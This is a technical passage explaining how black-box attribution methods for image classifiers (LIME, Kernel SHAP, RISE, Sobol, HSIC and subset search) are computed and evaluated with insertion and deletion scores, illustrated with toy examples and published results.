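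The scores also don't measure whether a map correctly identifies evidence against the class, because they depend on the order of the regions and not on the signs of their values. If a map gave the lake −0.50 and the halves of the bird 0.40 and 0.30, the order would be A, B, C and the scores would be as good as before, even though the map would be wrong because the lake raises the response. Xplique's documentation advises against taking absolute values before scoring, because a strongly negative region would then rank near the top. InterpretDL's code does take absolute values when a map has separate values for each colour channel, before adding the channels together. In this example, that step would change the order to C, A, B and lower the insertion score from 0.600 to 0.533.

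The raw scores depend on the classifier's confidence as well as the quality of the ordering. Suppose that a second photograph produces exactly one third of every response in the toy table. The ordering A, B, C is just as good there, but its insertion score falls to 0.200, which counts as worse, and its deletion score falls to 0.078, which counts as better. Petsiuk and colleagues may have encountered this effect when they compared ResNet50 with VGG16, an older and weaker classifier. They wrote that the values were better for ResNet50 and considered this natural. That is true of insertion, where RISE scored 0.7267 on ResNet50 and 0.6663 on VGG16, but all four methods they tested had better deletion scores on VGG16, where RISE scored 0.0980 compared with 0.1076 on ResNet50. Generally lower probabilities on VGG16 would produce this pattern, although they did not test that explanation.

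A common remedy is to normalise the curve. Dividing every response by G(V) gives both of these photographs the same scores, 0.667 and 0.259. If pure fill also produces a response, the curve can instead be rescaled so that G(∅) becomes 0 and G(V) becomes 1. Gomez and colleagues divide by the highest response on the curve, which is riskier because each ordering then has its own divisor. Suppose a photograph has a full response of 0.60, and two orderings give insertion responses of 0.95, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.60, 0.60, 0.60. The first ordering's response is at least as high at every step, and its raw score is 0.717 against 0.600. Dividing by the maximum reverses the ranking, with scores of 0.754 for the first ordering and 1.000 for the second.

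Another choice is between probabilities and logits, the class scores that a network computes before converting them into probabilities. Xplique's *API* supports both. A class's probability depends on the scores of all classes, so hiding a boat can raise the probability of "bird" without adding evidence for a bird. Logits avoid this problem, but they have no fixed range, so their averages over images are hard to interpret.

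The choice between probabilities and logits can also change which ordering scores higher. Suppose A alone gave a target probability of 0.01 instead of 0.10. With probabilities, A, B, C would still have a higher insertion score than C, A, B, at 0.570 against 0.533. In a classifier with two classes, the difference between the logits is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the target probability. Averaging that difference gives −0.34 for A, B, C and 0.31 for C, A, B. The logarithm turns a small probability into a large negative number, so the very low probability at the first step of A, B, C outweighs the high probability at the second.

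Petsiuk et al. and Gomez et al. use the class that the classifier predicts as the target. InterpretDL's code likewise selects the class with the highest probability on the unmodified image. Someone who wanted to explain a misclassified image using the correct class as the target would have to change the code, because otherwise the curves would show the probability of the predicted class.

### Average highest confidence

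Average highest confidence is the peak of the insertion curve, averaged over the images. For one ordering, the peak is

M = max G(P_t), for t = 0 to n

The full image is a prefix of every ordering, so M is always at least G(V). In the toy example, no subset produces a higher response than the full photograph, so all six orderings have M = 0.90. M can distinguish between orderings only when some part of the image produces a higher response than the whole.

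This is most useful for misclassified photographs. With the correct class as the target, G(V) is low, and a high M shows that the ordering isolated a part of the image that the classifier recognises correctly. M does not measure how many regions this took.

Gu and colleagues report all three measures for 5,000 photographs that CLIP ViT-L/14, a version of CLIP, classified correctly:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Average highest confidence |
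|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.4404 | 0.4783 | 0.9081 |
| HSIC | 0.6755 | 0.2617 | 0.9191 |
| RISE | 0.6364 | 0.3161 | 0.9282 |
| Greedy search | 0.8239 | 0.1388 | 0.9707 |

HSIC scores 0.235 higher than the gradient map on insertion but only 0.011 higher on highest confidence, because even a poor ordering reaches a high value once the full image is inserted. RISE is worse than HSIC on insertion and deletion but slightly better on highest confidence.

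Gu and colleagues also report a stricter version limited to prefixes that cover at most half of the image. On misclassified photographs, with the classifier's wrong prediction as the target, the gradient map's average highest confidence is 0.6933 over all prefixes and 0.3118 within the first half. Prefixes that reveal more than half of the photograph therefore account for most of the 0.6933, and they are of little use to someone looking for a compact explanation of the error.

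## Estimating importance from random masks

HSIC and RISE, two of the methods in that comparison, run the classifier on many random subsets of the regions and compute one importance value per region from all the responses together, instead of searching for an ordering. LIME, Kernel SHAP and Sobol attribution also work this way. In all five, a random mask determines which regions are visible, each mask requires one query, and sorting the values gives an ordering. The methods differ in how they draw the masks and what they calculate from the responses.

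### Fitting a linear model

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which approximates the classifier's behaviour around one image by a sum with one weight per region:

1. Divide the image into superpixels.
2. Choose at random how many regions to keep, then which ones, and grey out the rest.
3. Query the classifier on the result, and repeat for N masks.
4. Give each mask a weight that shrinks as the altered image gets further from the original.
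5. Find the region weights that best predict the responses.

The last step minimises

Σ π(S) · [G(S) − w₀ − (sum of wᵢ over the regions i in S)]²

over the sampled subsets S, with π(S) = exp(−D²/σ²). Here D is the distance between the altered image and the original, and σ is a width that the user sets. Before the final fit, LIME selects K regions with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes many weights to exactly zero. Ribeiro and colleagues used K = 10 for their image examples. That keeps the explanation short, but it leaves all the other regions tied at zero, and the insertion and deletion scores need a complete ordering.

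The width affects the estimates considerably. If all eight subsets of the toy photograph get equal weight, the fit gives 0.35 to each half of the bird and 0.25 to the lake. If each hidden region halves a subset's weight, the values become 0.411 and 0.211. As the width shrinks further, they approach 0.50 and 0.10, the drops from removing each region alone from the complete photograph.

A linear formula also can't represent an interaction between the bird's two halves. The equal-weight fit accounts for 81 per cent of the variance in the toy responses, but it predicts 0.60 for the whole bird when the true response is 0.80. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a strongly non-linear classifier may have no faithful explanation of this form. They suggest measuring the fit on the sampled masks and showing the result to the user.

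Kernel SHAP keeps the linear fit but replaces LIME's weighting with one derived from game theory, in order to estimate Shapley values. The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members. For an image region, it is the increase in the response when that region is added, averaged over every order in which the regions could be added. In the toy photograph, A comes first in two of the six orders and adds 0.10 each time. It adds 0.70 when it comes second after B, 0.10 when it comes second after C, and 0.50 in each of the two orders where it comes last. The average is 2.00/6 = 0.333. B has the same value and C has 0.233, so the three add up to 0.90, the response to the full photograph.

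Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that Shapley values are the only values for a linear explanation with three properties:

- The values add up to the difference between the output being explained and the output with nothing shown.
- A feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
- If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much in every context, its value does not fall.

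They also proved that weighted regression recovers these values if each subset S has the weight

π(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)]

where |S| is the number of regions shown and C(n, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and full subsets, so the fit has to match G(∅) and G(V) exactly. LIME's weighting favours subsets close to the full image, whereas this one treats nearly empty and nearly full subsets alike. With 49 regions, about 23 per cent of masks drawn in proportion to it either show a single region or hide a single region.

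The proof covers a fit to all 2^n subsets, as *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) points out, but in practice Kernel SHAP fits a sample of them. The values, like the responses, also depend on the fill. Lundberg and Lee's definition handles a missing feature by averaging the model's predictions over the values that feature could have taken. A single image with average values in the gaps gives the same answer only if the features are independent and the model is linear. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes more generally that Kernel SHAP's correctness depends on how the masked input is evaluated.

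The three properties also do not imply that sorting by Shapley value gives the most faithful ordering. *WeightedSHAP* (2022) tested other weightings of the contexts on tabular data and found that the top-ranked features under these weightings recovered the model's predictions with less error than the top-ranked features under the Shapley value.

### Averaging the responses

RISE does no fitting. Petsiuk and colleagues define a pixel's importance as the expected response over random masks, given that the mask shows the pixel. With N masks, the estimate is

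importance = [1/(N · p)] · (sum of the responses to the masks that show the pixel)

where p is the probability that a mask shows it, one half in their experiments. In the toy photograph, the four subsets containing A give 0.10, 0.80, 0.40 and 0.90, for an average of 0.55. B also gets 0.55 and C gets 0.50. A region with no effect at all would still get 0.375, the average response over all eight subsets, so the lake's 0.50 is only 0.125 above that of a useless region.

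Petsiuk and colleagues draw a 7 × 7 grid of random zeros and ones, enlarge it smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, and crop it at a random offset. They don't switch pixels off independently because small changes to scattered pixels can cause large swings in a network's output. For a 224 × 224 image, the mask is 256 × 256 before cropping, so the grid can shift by up to one 32-pixel cell in each direction. The smoothing dims pixels near cell borders instead of removing them, and the final map is smooth. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that one must ignore this smoothing for a pixel's importance to be exactly the mean prediction with that pixel included.

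### Variance and dependence

The other two methods come from sensitivity analysis, which engineers use to find which inputs of a simulation affect its output most. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) treats the response as random, because the masks are random, and estimates how much of its variance each region causes. A region's first-order Sobol index is the share of the variance it causes by itself. Its total index adds the shares caused by all interactions that involve it.

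To estimate the total indices, they draw two lists of N masks. For each region, they copy the first list but take that region's entries from the second, so that each copied mask differs from its original in one region at most. Then

total index of region i = (average squared change in response between original and copy) / (2 · variance of the response)

Every region needs its own copied list, so the method takes N(n + 2) queries. With N = 32 and an 11 × 11 grid (n = 121), this comes to 32 × 123 = 3,936 queries. Mask entries can take any value between 0 and 1, so a region can be partly faded. The entries come from a quasi-Monte Carlo sequence, a deterministic list of points that covers the possible masks more evenly than random draws.

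With plain on-off masks, the toy classifier's first-order indices are 0.325 for each half of the bird and 0.166 for the lake, and the total indices are 0.503 and 0.185. The halves increase the most because the interaction between them accounts for another 0.166 of the variance. Fel and colleagues found that including interactions helped on real networks too. For ResNet50V2 on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, the deletion score was 0.121 with the total index and 0.170 with the first-order index, and the gaps were similar on three other networks. Sampling noise may explain some of the difference, because the first-order estimate subtracts one noisy quantity from another.

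HSIC, the method of *Making Sense of Dependence*, measures statistical dependence between the mask and the response. It starts from p masks that show each region with probability one half. For each region, it builds a p × p table K that records which pairs of masks agree on that region, and a second table L that records how similar the two responses in each pair are. The importance is

HSIC = trace(K H L H) / (p − 1)²

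where multiplying by H subtracts the averages from the rows and columns. The result is high if masks that agree on the region also tend to produce similar responses, and close to zero if agreement makes no difference. It can detect effects that an average misses, such as a region that makes the response more variable without raising or lowering it overall.

The same masks can also be used to find interactions between patches. Subtracting two patches' separate HSIC values from their joint value leaves the part that depends on both. In a photograph of a puma, the patches containing the left and right whiskers had an interaction of 9.2, compared with 8.2 for the most important single patch. A 7 × 7 grid has 1,176 pairs, all of which can be scored without extra queries. However, the paper's examples are hand-picked, and the paper reports that not all images show significant interactions.

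Sobol indices and HSIC values have no sign, so a region that strongly lowers the response looks important. Suppose the toy photograph also had a boat that halved the response whenever it was visible. The total indices would be 0.438 for each half of the bird, 0.217 for the boat and 0.161 for the lake. Sorting by these indices would put the boat ahead of the lake, although the boat only lowers the response. RISE would put the boat last, at 0.188 against 0.375 for the lake.

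Fel and colleagues therefore tried multiplying each total index by +1 if hiding that region alone lowers the response, or by −1 if hiding it raises the response. The signed version did better in three of four tests of whether the map's peak falls on the labelled object. The photographs in these tests often contain several kinds of object. On ImageNet, the signed version worsened the deletion score from 0.121 to 0.145. The sign is measured with the rest of the image visible, and may be different when other regions are also hidden.

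### Five methods on one photograph

The toy photograph has only eight subsets, so each method can use all of them and avoid sampling error. The HSIC row uses the median response as the scale for comparing responses.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, equal weights | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.250 |
| LIME, weight halved per hidden region | 0.411 | 0.411 | 0.211 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.233 |
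| RISE | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.500 |
| Sobol, first-order | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.166 |
| Sobol, total | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.185 |
| HSIC | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.037 |

In every row, the two halves of the bird rank ahead of the lake, even though the lake is the strongest single region. Each half adds a lot when the other is already visible, and the average over contexts includes this gain. The resulting ordering, A, B, C, has the best insertion score of any ordering for this photograph. However, its first region is half a bird, with a response of 0.10, so the same values would mislead someone who wanted the best single-region explanation.

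### Sampling error

Fifty regions have too many subsets to query them all, so the importance values are estimates from a random sample of masks. The standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of masks, so halving it takes four times as many masks.

Ranking regions with close values therefore takes many queries. RISE's values for A and C differ by 0.05. With 100 random masks, the standard error of that difference is 0.067, larger than the difference. Reducing the standard error to 0.025 takes about 720 masks, even though the photograph's regions have only eight subsets.

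Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, examined the error of Kernel SHAP by explaining one prediction about census incomes 250 times. Almost all of the error was random variation between runs rather than systematic bias. They recommended querying each mask together with its complement, which shows the regions that the mask hides, and found that this made the estimates converge in fewer queries. The original Kernel SHAP gave no guidance on how many masks to use, so they also proposed estimating the variance during sampling and stopping once it is small enough. LIME's inventors described it as fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that fitting it involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

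Finer grids make the problem worse because smaller regions usually have smaller effects, while the random masking of the other regions keeps the response varying. If a region's effect halves and the response varies as much as before, estimating that effect with the same relative precision takes four times as many masks. For Sobol indices, the number of queries also grows linearly with the number of regions. At N = 32, a 7 × 7 grid needs 1,632 queries and an 11 × 11 grid needs 3,936. *Making Sense of Dependence* argues that HSIC avoids this growth, because its error with p queries shrinks at the same rate as the error of Sobol indices with p(n + 2) queries. But the argument concerns rates, and the two methods estimate different quantities, so it does not imply that HSIC is 51 times as efficient on a 7 × 7 grid.

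Fel and colleagues measured how quickly each method's ranking of regions stabilizes. For 500 ImageNet photographs, they used rank correlation to compare the method's ranking after a limited number of queries with its ranking after 10,000. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical.

| Queries | Sobol | RISE |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 7,000 | 0.97 | 0.73 |

So RISE's ranking for a single photograph was still changing noticeably near 8,000 queries, the number used in its published experiments. This isn't visible in the published scores because averaging over a large set of images cancels most of the noise in each one. Over three runs on ResNet50, RISE's average deletion score varied by only about 0.0005. Someone who needs to explain one photograph doesn't have the benefit of this averaging, and should run RISE twice with different masks to see whether the ranking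 holds.

### Query counts and reported scores

The original papers used very different numbers of queries. Ribeiro and colleagues timed LIME with 5,000 samples on random forests, a much cheaper kind of classifier, and reported about ten minutes per image for the Inception network. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. Fel and colleagues used 3,936, and *Making Sense of Dependence* used 764 in a fast version of HSIC and 1,536 in a more accurate one. The HSIC paper also compared all five methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs classified by ResNet50:

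| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.186 | 0.472 | 6.5 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.185 | 0.480 | 4.1 |
| RISE | 0.114 | 0.554 | 8.4 |
| Sobol, total | 0.121 | 0.370 | 5.3 |
| HSIC, 764 queries | 0.106 | 0.470 | 1.0 |
| HSIC, 1,536 queries | 0.105 | 0.481 | 1.7 |

Doubling the number of queries for HSIC improved its deletion score by 0.001 and its insertion score by 0.011. Sobol indices did well on deletion but had the worst insertion score of the five. Two white-box methods in the same comparison, Grad-CAM++ and VarGrad, had insertion scores of 0.497 and 0.527, higher than every black-box method except RISE. Both took about a tenth of a second.

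LIME's low ranking may be partly due to its settings. When Petsiuk and colleagues ran it with 1,000 samples on the same kind of network, it beat Grad-CAM on both scores and ranked second to RISE. The two evaluations used different fills, and probably different superpixels and kernel widths.

Adding queries eventually helps very little. Sobol's deletion score on ResNet50V2 improved from 0.151 at 492 queries to 0.123 at 1,968, but only to 0.121 at 3,936. Removing pixels in random order scored 0.235, so 492 queries were enough for most of the improvement over chance.

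### What one value per region adds and loses

An ordering only ranks the bird above the lake, whereas the Shapley values also show that each half of the bird contributes 0.333 and the lake 0.233. However, Shapley values are shares of the response, Sobol indices are shares of its variance, and HSIC values have no natural scale, so comparing values across methods makes little sense.

Random masks do not depend on earlier responses, so all the queries can run in parallel if the hardware allows it, whereas each step of a search depends on the result of the previous one. Each query also returns a probability for every class, so the same responses can be used to explain several classes. For example, one set of masks can be used to explain both the 0.90 the classifier gave to "bird" and the 0.04 it gave to "boat", while two searches would follow different paths and need separate queries.

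The disadvantage is that an average does not describe a region's effect in any particular context, and it depends on which contexts the masks cover. On a 7 × 7 grid, RISE's masks show about half of the cells, and only about one mask in 52,000 shows ten or fewer. Such small subsets determine the first steps of an insertion curve, but a run of 8,000 masks has about an 86 per cent chance of containing none of them. Kernel SHAP covers them much better, with about 35 per cent of its masks showing ten regions or fewer.

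Redundant regions cause a different problem. Suppose a photograph shows two identical birds and a nest. Either bird alone gives a response of 0.60, the second bird adds nothing, and the nest always adds 0.25. The Shapley values are 0.30 for each bird and 0.25 for the nest, so the birds rank highest, although together they give only 0.60 and a bird with the nest would give 0.85. RISE and the total Sobol indices also rank both birds first. With a third identical bird, each bird's Shapley value falls to 0.20 and the nest ranks first, although any one bird gives more than twice the nest's response. Kumar and colleagues had described this tendency of Shapley values to underrate related features, and Chen and colleagues cite it as one of their reasons for searching over subsets.

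The insertion and deletion scores rank two orderings of the regions in the two-bird photograph differently. "Bird, nest, bird" has the better insertion score, at 0.767 against 0.683 for "bird, bird, nest". But "bird, bird, nest" has the better deletion score, at 0.367 against 0.483, because the classifier's response stays high until both birds are gone. Averaging over contexts therefore makes it harder to find a small set of regions that suffices, but not necessarily harder to find all the regions that must be removed before the classifier stops responding.

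## Choosing the objective that a subset should maximise

A search over subsets avoids averaging over contexts, because it tests each region together with the regions already chosen. The ordering it finds depends on the objective F, and the response G alone can be a poor objective. On the toy photograph, a search that always adds the region that gives the highest response when added starts with the lake, which gives a response of 0.30. It then adds half of the bird, which raises the response to 0.40, and completes the bird only at the last step. The whole bird without the lake would give 0.80, twice the response the search reaches after two steps.

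### Earlier objectives and the trouble with raw confidence

Shitole and colleagues (2021) searched for the smallest sets of regions that keep 90 per cent of the full response. They used beam search, which carries several promising subsets forward at each step instead of one. Elenberg and colleagues (2017) treated explanation as choosing a subset with the highest value, and used a streaming algorithm, which considers candidates one at a time as they arrive. Jianbo Chen and colleagues (2018) trained a second network to select the important features of each input.

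Chen and colleagues, reviewing this work in 2025, report that the streaming method was more efficient than LIME and gave similar results, and that the learned selector has limited scalability. They also object that studies of this kind kept only the selected pixels and checked whether the model still recognised the image. That check shows whether the selected pixels are sufficient, but not what happens when only those pixels are removed.

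The 90 per cent rule works poorly when the classifier's response to the full image is low. If the true class of a misclassified photograph scores 0.05, a subset needs only 0.045 to qualify, and almost any patch of background might reach that.

Chen and colleagues add that searching on changes in confidence alone is often unstable. A likely reason is that the early steps provide very little information. With 49 regions, the first step compares images that each show one region, with fill covering the other 98 per cent or so. The classifier may assign the target class a probability near zero for most of these images, so a difference as small as that between 0.003 and 0.002 can decide which region comes first, and every later step builds on that choice.

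Chen and colleagues also measured how abruptly the response can change. For three models, they revealed the regions of 1,000 correctly classified images in order and counted the steps that changed the response by more than 0.5. Such jumps were more frequent in models with more parameters or larger-scale pre-training. For ImageBind, falls of more than 0.5 were more frequent in misclassified images than in correctly classified ones. When adding one region changes the response by more than half of its possible range, the response before that step may be a poor predictor of the change. They caution that a single strong region can also cause a jump, so the counts do not prove that regions interact.

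### The four-part objective

In 2024, Chen and colleagues proposed an objective that adds four terms with equal weights. The feature vector h(S) is what the network computes when only the regions in S are visible, and the target vector f represents what the search should find. The cosine similarity of two vectors, cos, is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Their distance is 1 minus their cosine similarity.

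| Term | Formula | High when |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 1 − K / Σ(e_k + 1), over the K classes | A separate network finds the visible part familiar |
| Effectiveness | Σ over regions i in S of the distance from h(i) to the nearest h(j), for j in S other than i | The chosen regions differ from one another |
| Consistency | cos(h(S), f) | The chosen part resembles the target |
| Collaboration | 1 − cos(h(V without S), f) | The remaining part no longer resembles the target |

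The confidence term comes from an extra ResNet-101 trained by evidential deep learning. An ordinary classifier has to divide a total probability of 1 among its classes even when the image shows nothing recognisable. An evidential network instead outputs an amount of evidence e_k for each class. If it finds almost none, the sum in the formula is close to K and the confidence is close to 0. With 200 bird species and total evidence of 1,800, the confidence is 1 − 200/2,000 = 0.90. During training, the network minimises

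−log[(e_true + 1) / Σ(e_k + 1)]

which rewards it for concentrating evidence on the true class. Chen and colleagues use the term to steer the search away from masked images that look unlike the training data. But the formula does not mention the target class, so a subset that clearly shows a boat can score as well as one that clearly shows a bird.

Effectiveness discourages the search from choosing several regions with the same content. In the photograph of two identical birds and a nest, once the first bird is chosen, adding the second contributes a distance of zero, while adding the nest contributes more. This term also ignores the target class. It sums over all the chosen regions, so it can keep growing as the subset grows, whereas each of the other terms has a fixed range.

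To measure consistency, the bird experiments set f to the classifier's last-layer weights for the target class. The face experiments set f to the feature vector of the complete photograph, so consistency there measures how well a few regions reproduce the network's representation of the whole face. Both versions differ from the response because cosine similarity ignores competing classes. A subset's similarity to "bird" can rise while its similarity to "boat" rises more, which lowers the probability of "bird".

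Collaboration applies the same comparison to the regions not selected. Chen and colleagues introduced it for regions that have little effect alone but are indispensable in a group, and they consider it most useful early in the search. The halves of the toy bird are regions of this kind.

### What a probability-only version keeps

Effectiveness, consistency and collaboration all need feature vectors, and the bird experiments also need the classifier's weights. The confidence term needs a second network, which is a problem even with full access to the classifier, because the second network's estimate of how familiar an input is influences the explanation even if the classifier would produce a different estimate.

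In 2025, Chen and colleagues replaced the evidential network with the entropy of the classifier's own output:

confidence = 1 + (Σ p_k log p_k) / log K

This equals 1 when one class has all the probability and 0 when every class has the same probability. It requires no access to the model's internals, but the interface has to return the probability of every class.

If only probabilities are available, G(S) can replace consistency and 1 − G(V without S) can replace collaboration, but effectiveness has no obvious counterpart. This substitution can bring back some of the instability of raw confidence, because many small subsets may give nearly the same probability for the target class even when their feature vectors differ measurably.

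### What the four terms contribute

Besides the birds and the Celeb-A faces, the 2024 experiments compared HSIC maps with the grouped search on a second set of faces, VGG-Face2:

| Images | Insertion, HSIC | Insertion, search | Deletion, HSIC | Deletion, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celeb-A faces | 0.5692 | 0.5752 | 0.1151 | 0.1054 |
| VGG-Face2 faces | 0.6694 | 0.6705 | 0.1317 | 0.1304 |
| CUB-200-2011 birds | 0.6843 | 0.7262 | 0.0647 | 0.0613 |

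Chen and colleagues summarise these results as average improvements of 4.9 per cent in deletion and 2.5 per cent in insertion. Most of the insertion gain comes from the bird images, where HSIC was not the strongest map and Grad-CAM alone scored 0.7224, only 0.0038 below the search. On VGG-Face2 the search improved insertion by 0.2 per cent, which Chen and colleagues suggest may be due to noisy images.

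The search was then repeated with some of the objective's terms removed, always using regions grouped by the HSIC map. The faces in this table are from Celeb-A.

| Terms in the objective | Birds, insertion | Birds, deletion | Faces, insertion | Faces, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.3455 | 0.3850 | 0.1795 | 0.3161 |
| Effectiveness | 0.6383 | 0.0835 | 0.5615 | 0.1211 |
| Consistency | 0.6905 | 0.1019 | 0.2291 | 0.2849 |
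| Collaboration | 0.5409 | 0.0771 | 0.3053 | 0.1591 |
| Confidence and effectiveness | 0.6624 | 0.0865 | 0.5714 | 0.1075 |
| Consistency and collaboration | 0.7181 | 0.0641 | 0.3617 | 0.1558 |
| All except effectiveness | 0.7227 | 0.0623 | 0.2616 | 0.1993 |
| All four | 0.7262 | 0.0613 | 0.5752 | 0.1054 |

On bird images, an objective with only the consistency and collaboration terms reaches an insertion score of 0.7181. Adding the other two terms raises the score by only 0.0081.

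The pattern is reversed for faces. Consistency and collaboration together score 0.3617, far below the 0.5692 that the HSIC map scores without any search. Confidence and effectiveness together score 0.5714, although neither term refers to the person being recognised. The regions come from a map made for that person, so they carry some information about the target. That can't fully explain the score, because confidence alone scores 0.1795 with the same regions.

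Chen and colleagues note that effectiveness is the key term for faces but do not explain why. This may be because choosing dissimilar regions of an aligned face quickly collects the eyes, nose and mouth, which a face recogniser usually needs. If so, the ordering would score well because of how face photographs are laid out, without showing which features identify a particular person.

Changing the weights on the bird photographs gave a similar picture to removing terms. Multiplying the weight of confidence by 20 cut the insertion score to 0.5979, while doing the same for consistency left it at 0.7276. The 2025 version gives consistency a weight of 20, collaboration 5, confidence 0.05 and effectiveness 0.01. Chen and colleagues tested these weights on small samples of 100 inputs. For CLIP on ImageNet photographs, they found:

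| Objective | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| All four terms | 0.7981 | 0.1203 |
| Without consistency | 0.6250 | 0.0975 |
| Without collaboration | 0.7181 | 0.2529 |
| Without confidence | 0.7989 | 0.1231 |
| Without effectiveness | 0.7986 | 0.1181 |

At these weights, removing the confidence or effectiveness term changes almost nothing, although on audio, removing confidence raised the insertion score from 0.3958 to 0.4279. Removing the collaboration term worsened both the insertion and deletion scores for every model tested, even though computing the insertion curve never involves removing a region.

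### The two-sided objective

Keeping only consistency and collaboration, and replacing similarities with probabilities, gives G(S) + 1 − G(V without S). In *PhaseWin*, Gu and colleagues write G(V) in place of 1:

F(S) = G(S) + [G(V) − G(V without S)]

Using G(V) instead of 1 shifts every subset's score by the same constant, so it doesn't change which subset scores highest. With G(V), the bracket is the drop in response when S is removed from the image. Gu and colleagues call the first part of the objective sufficiency and the second necessity. Each new candidate requires two queries, one for the chosen regions and one for the rest, while G(V) requires only one query for the whole search.

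For the toy photograph, the values are:

| S | G(S) | G(V) − G(V without S) | F(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| A and B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.40 |
| A and C, or B and C | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| A, B and C | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.80 |

A search on F starts with half of the bird, which scores 0.60, because the lake scores only 0.40. The two halves tie. If the search picks A, it then adds B, because F(AB) = 1.40 is higher than F(AC) = 1.20, and the final ordering is A, B, C.

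Each part alone would have led to a different ordering:

| Objective | Ordering found | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| G(S) | C, A, B | 0.533 | 0.300 |
| G(V) − G(V without S) | A, C, B | 0.467 | 0.167 |
| Both | A, B, C | 0.600 | 0.233 |

Adding the removal part improves the insertion score here because the search can then detect that half of the bird matters before the other half is visible. With the response alone, the search chooses the lake before it can detect this.

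The objective is also closely related to the two scores. With plain averages and one fill, averaging F over the prefixes of an ordering gives

average of F(P_t) = insertion + G(V) − deletion

For A, B, C, both sides equal 1.267. An ordering that maximises the sum of F over its prefixes, such as the target ordering in *Where Not to Learn*, therefore also maximises the difference between insertion and deletion.

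### The same objective for object detectors

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search*, applied the two-sided objective to object detectors, which return boxes with class scores instead of one probability per class. Their replacement for G(S) is

the highest value, over all boxes, of (overlap with the target box × score for the target class)

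where overlap is the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A box with an overlap of 0.8 and a score of 0.5 therefore counts as 0.40. They include boxes that the detector would normally discard for low confidence, so that the search has something to follow before the detector recognises the object.

They tested each part on objects in COCO photographs that the detector Grounding DINO had found correctly:

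| Objective | Insertion | Deletion | Average highest confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen part only | 0.5370 | 0.0799 | 0.6864 |
| Removal part only | 0.3632 | 0.0378 | 0.5967 |
| Both | 0.5459 | 0.0375 | 0.6873 |

The removal part halves the deletion score but raises the insertion score by only 0.0089, compared with 0.0800 in the CLIP test. So searching on the response alone was not unstable enough to ruin the insertion score here. The low-confidence boxes may be the reason, but Chen and colleagues did not test the search without them.

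The approach also works with less informative outputs. For Florence-2, which returns boxes without confidence scores, the objective was the overlap alone. On COCO, the search scored 0.7759 for insertion and 0.0479 for deletion, compared with 0.7477 and 0.0972 for D-RISE, a version of RISE for detectors.

### Weights, redundancy and saliency maps

Giving the two parts equal weight is a choice, and the weighting affects the toy search. The search adds regions in the order A, B, C only if the weight on G(S) is between half and twice the weight on the removal part. If the weight on G(S) is higher, the search starts with the lake again. If it is lower, the search adds the lake before the second half of the bird.

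The trade-off is milder in real models. In the 2025 CLIP test, raising the consistency weight from 5 to 40, with the collaboration weight fixed at 5, improved the insertion score from 0.7865 to 0.8059 but worsened the deletion score from 0.0958 to 0.1290.

With redundant evidence, the two-sided objective can miss the smallest sufficient set. In the earlier photograph of two birds and a nest, either bird gives 0.60, the second bird adds nothing and the nest always adds 0.25. The search begins with a bird. Adding the other bird gives F = 0.60 + 0.85 − 0.25 = 1.20, while adding the nest gives F = 0.85 + 0.85 − 0.60 = 1.10. The search therefore adds the second bird, although one bird and the nest would recover the full response of 0.85. Searching on G alone would find that pair. The effectiveness term, with enough weight, would also favour the nest, but a probability-only version lacks that term.

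In this photograph, G is better for someone who wants a compact set that suffices, and F is better for someone who wants to know what the classifier depends on.

The objective F can also be used to turn an ordering into a saliency map. Visual Precision Search (Chen et al.) gives the first region a base value and each later region the previous region's value minus the absolute change in F when the new region is added. For the ordering A, B, C with a base of 0, the values are 0, −0.80 and −1.20, which rescale to 1, 0.33 and 0. A and B, the two halves of the bird, are interchangeable but receive very different values, because B's large gain makes it score much lower than A under this rule.

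In 2025, Chen and colleagues used almost the same rule and compared it with equal steps between regions. They measured the correlation between the regions' values and the drop in the model's score when regions were removed. For CLIP, the correlation rose from 0.3208 with equal steps to 0.3334 with the rule, so the rule helped slightly on average, even though it can misrepresent regions that affect the score jointly.

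### Explaining wrong predictions

When the classifier is wrong, the search can target either the true class or the predicted one. In 2024, Chen and colleagues chose the true class. The next table shows the highest confidence for that class, averaged over 400 bird photographs that ResNet-101 misclassified, with limits on how much of the image a prefix may reveal. The RISE and superpixel results come from the 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues.

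| Ordering | Up to 25% revealed | Up to 50% revealed | No limit | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC map | 0.1709 | 0.2091 | 0.2493 | 0.1446 |
| RISE map | 0.2406 | 0.3032 | 0.3807 | 0.2238 |
| 2024 search, HSIC groups | 0.2430 | 0.3519 | 0.4513 | 0.1772 |
| 2025 search, superpixels | 0.3683 | 0.5016 | 0.6003 | 0.3694 |

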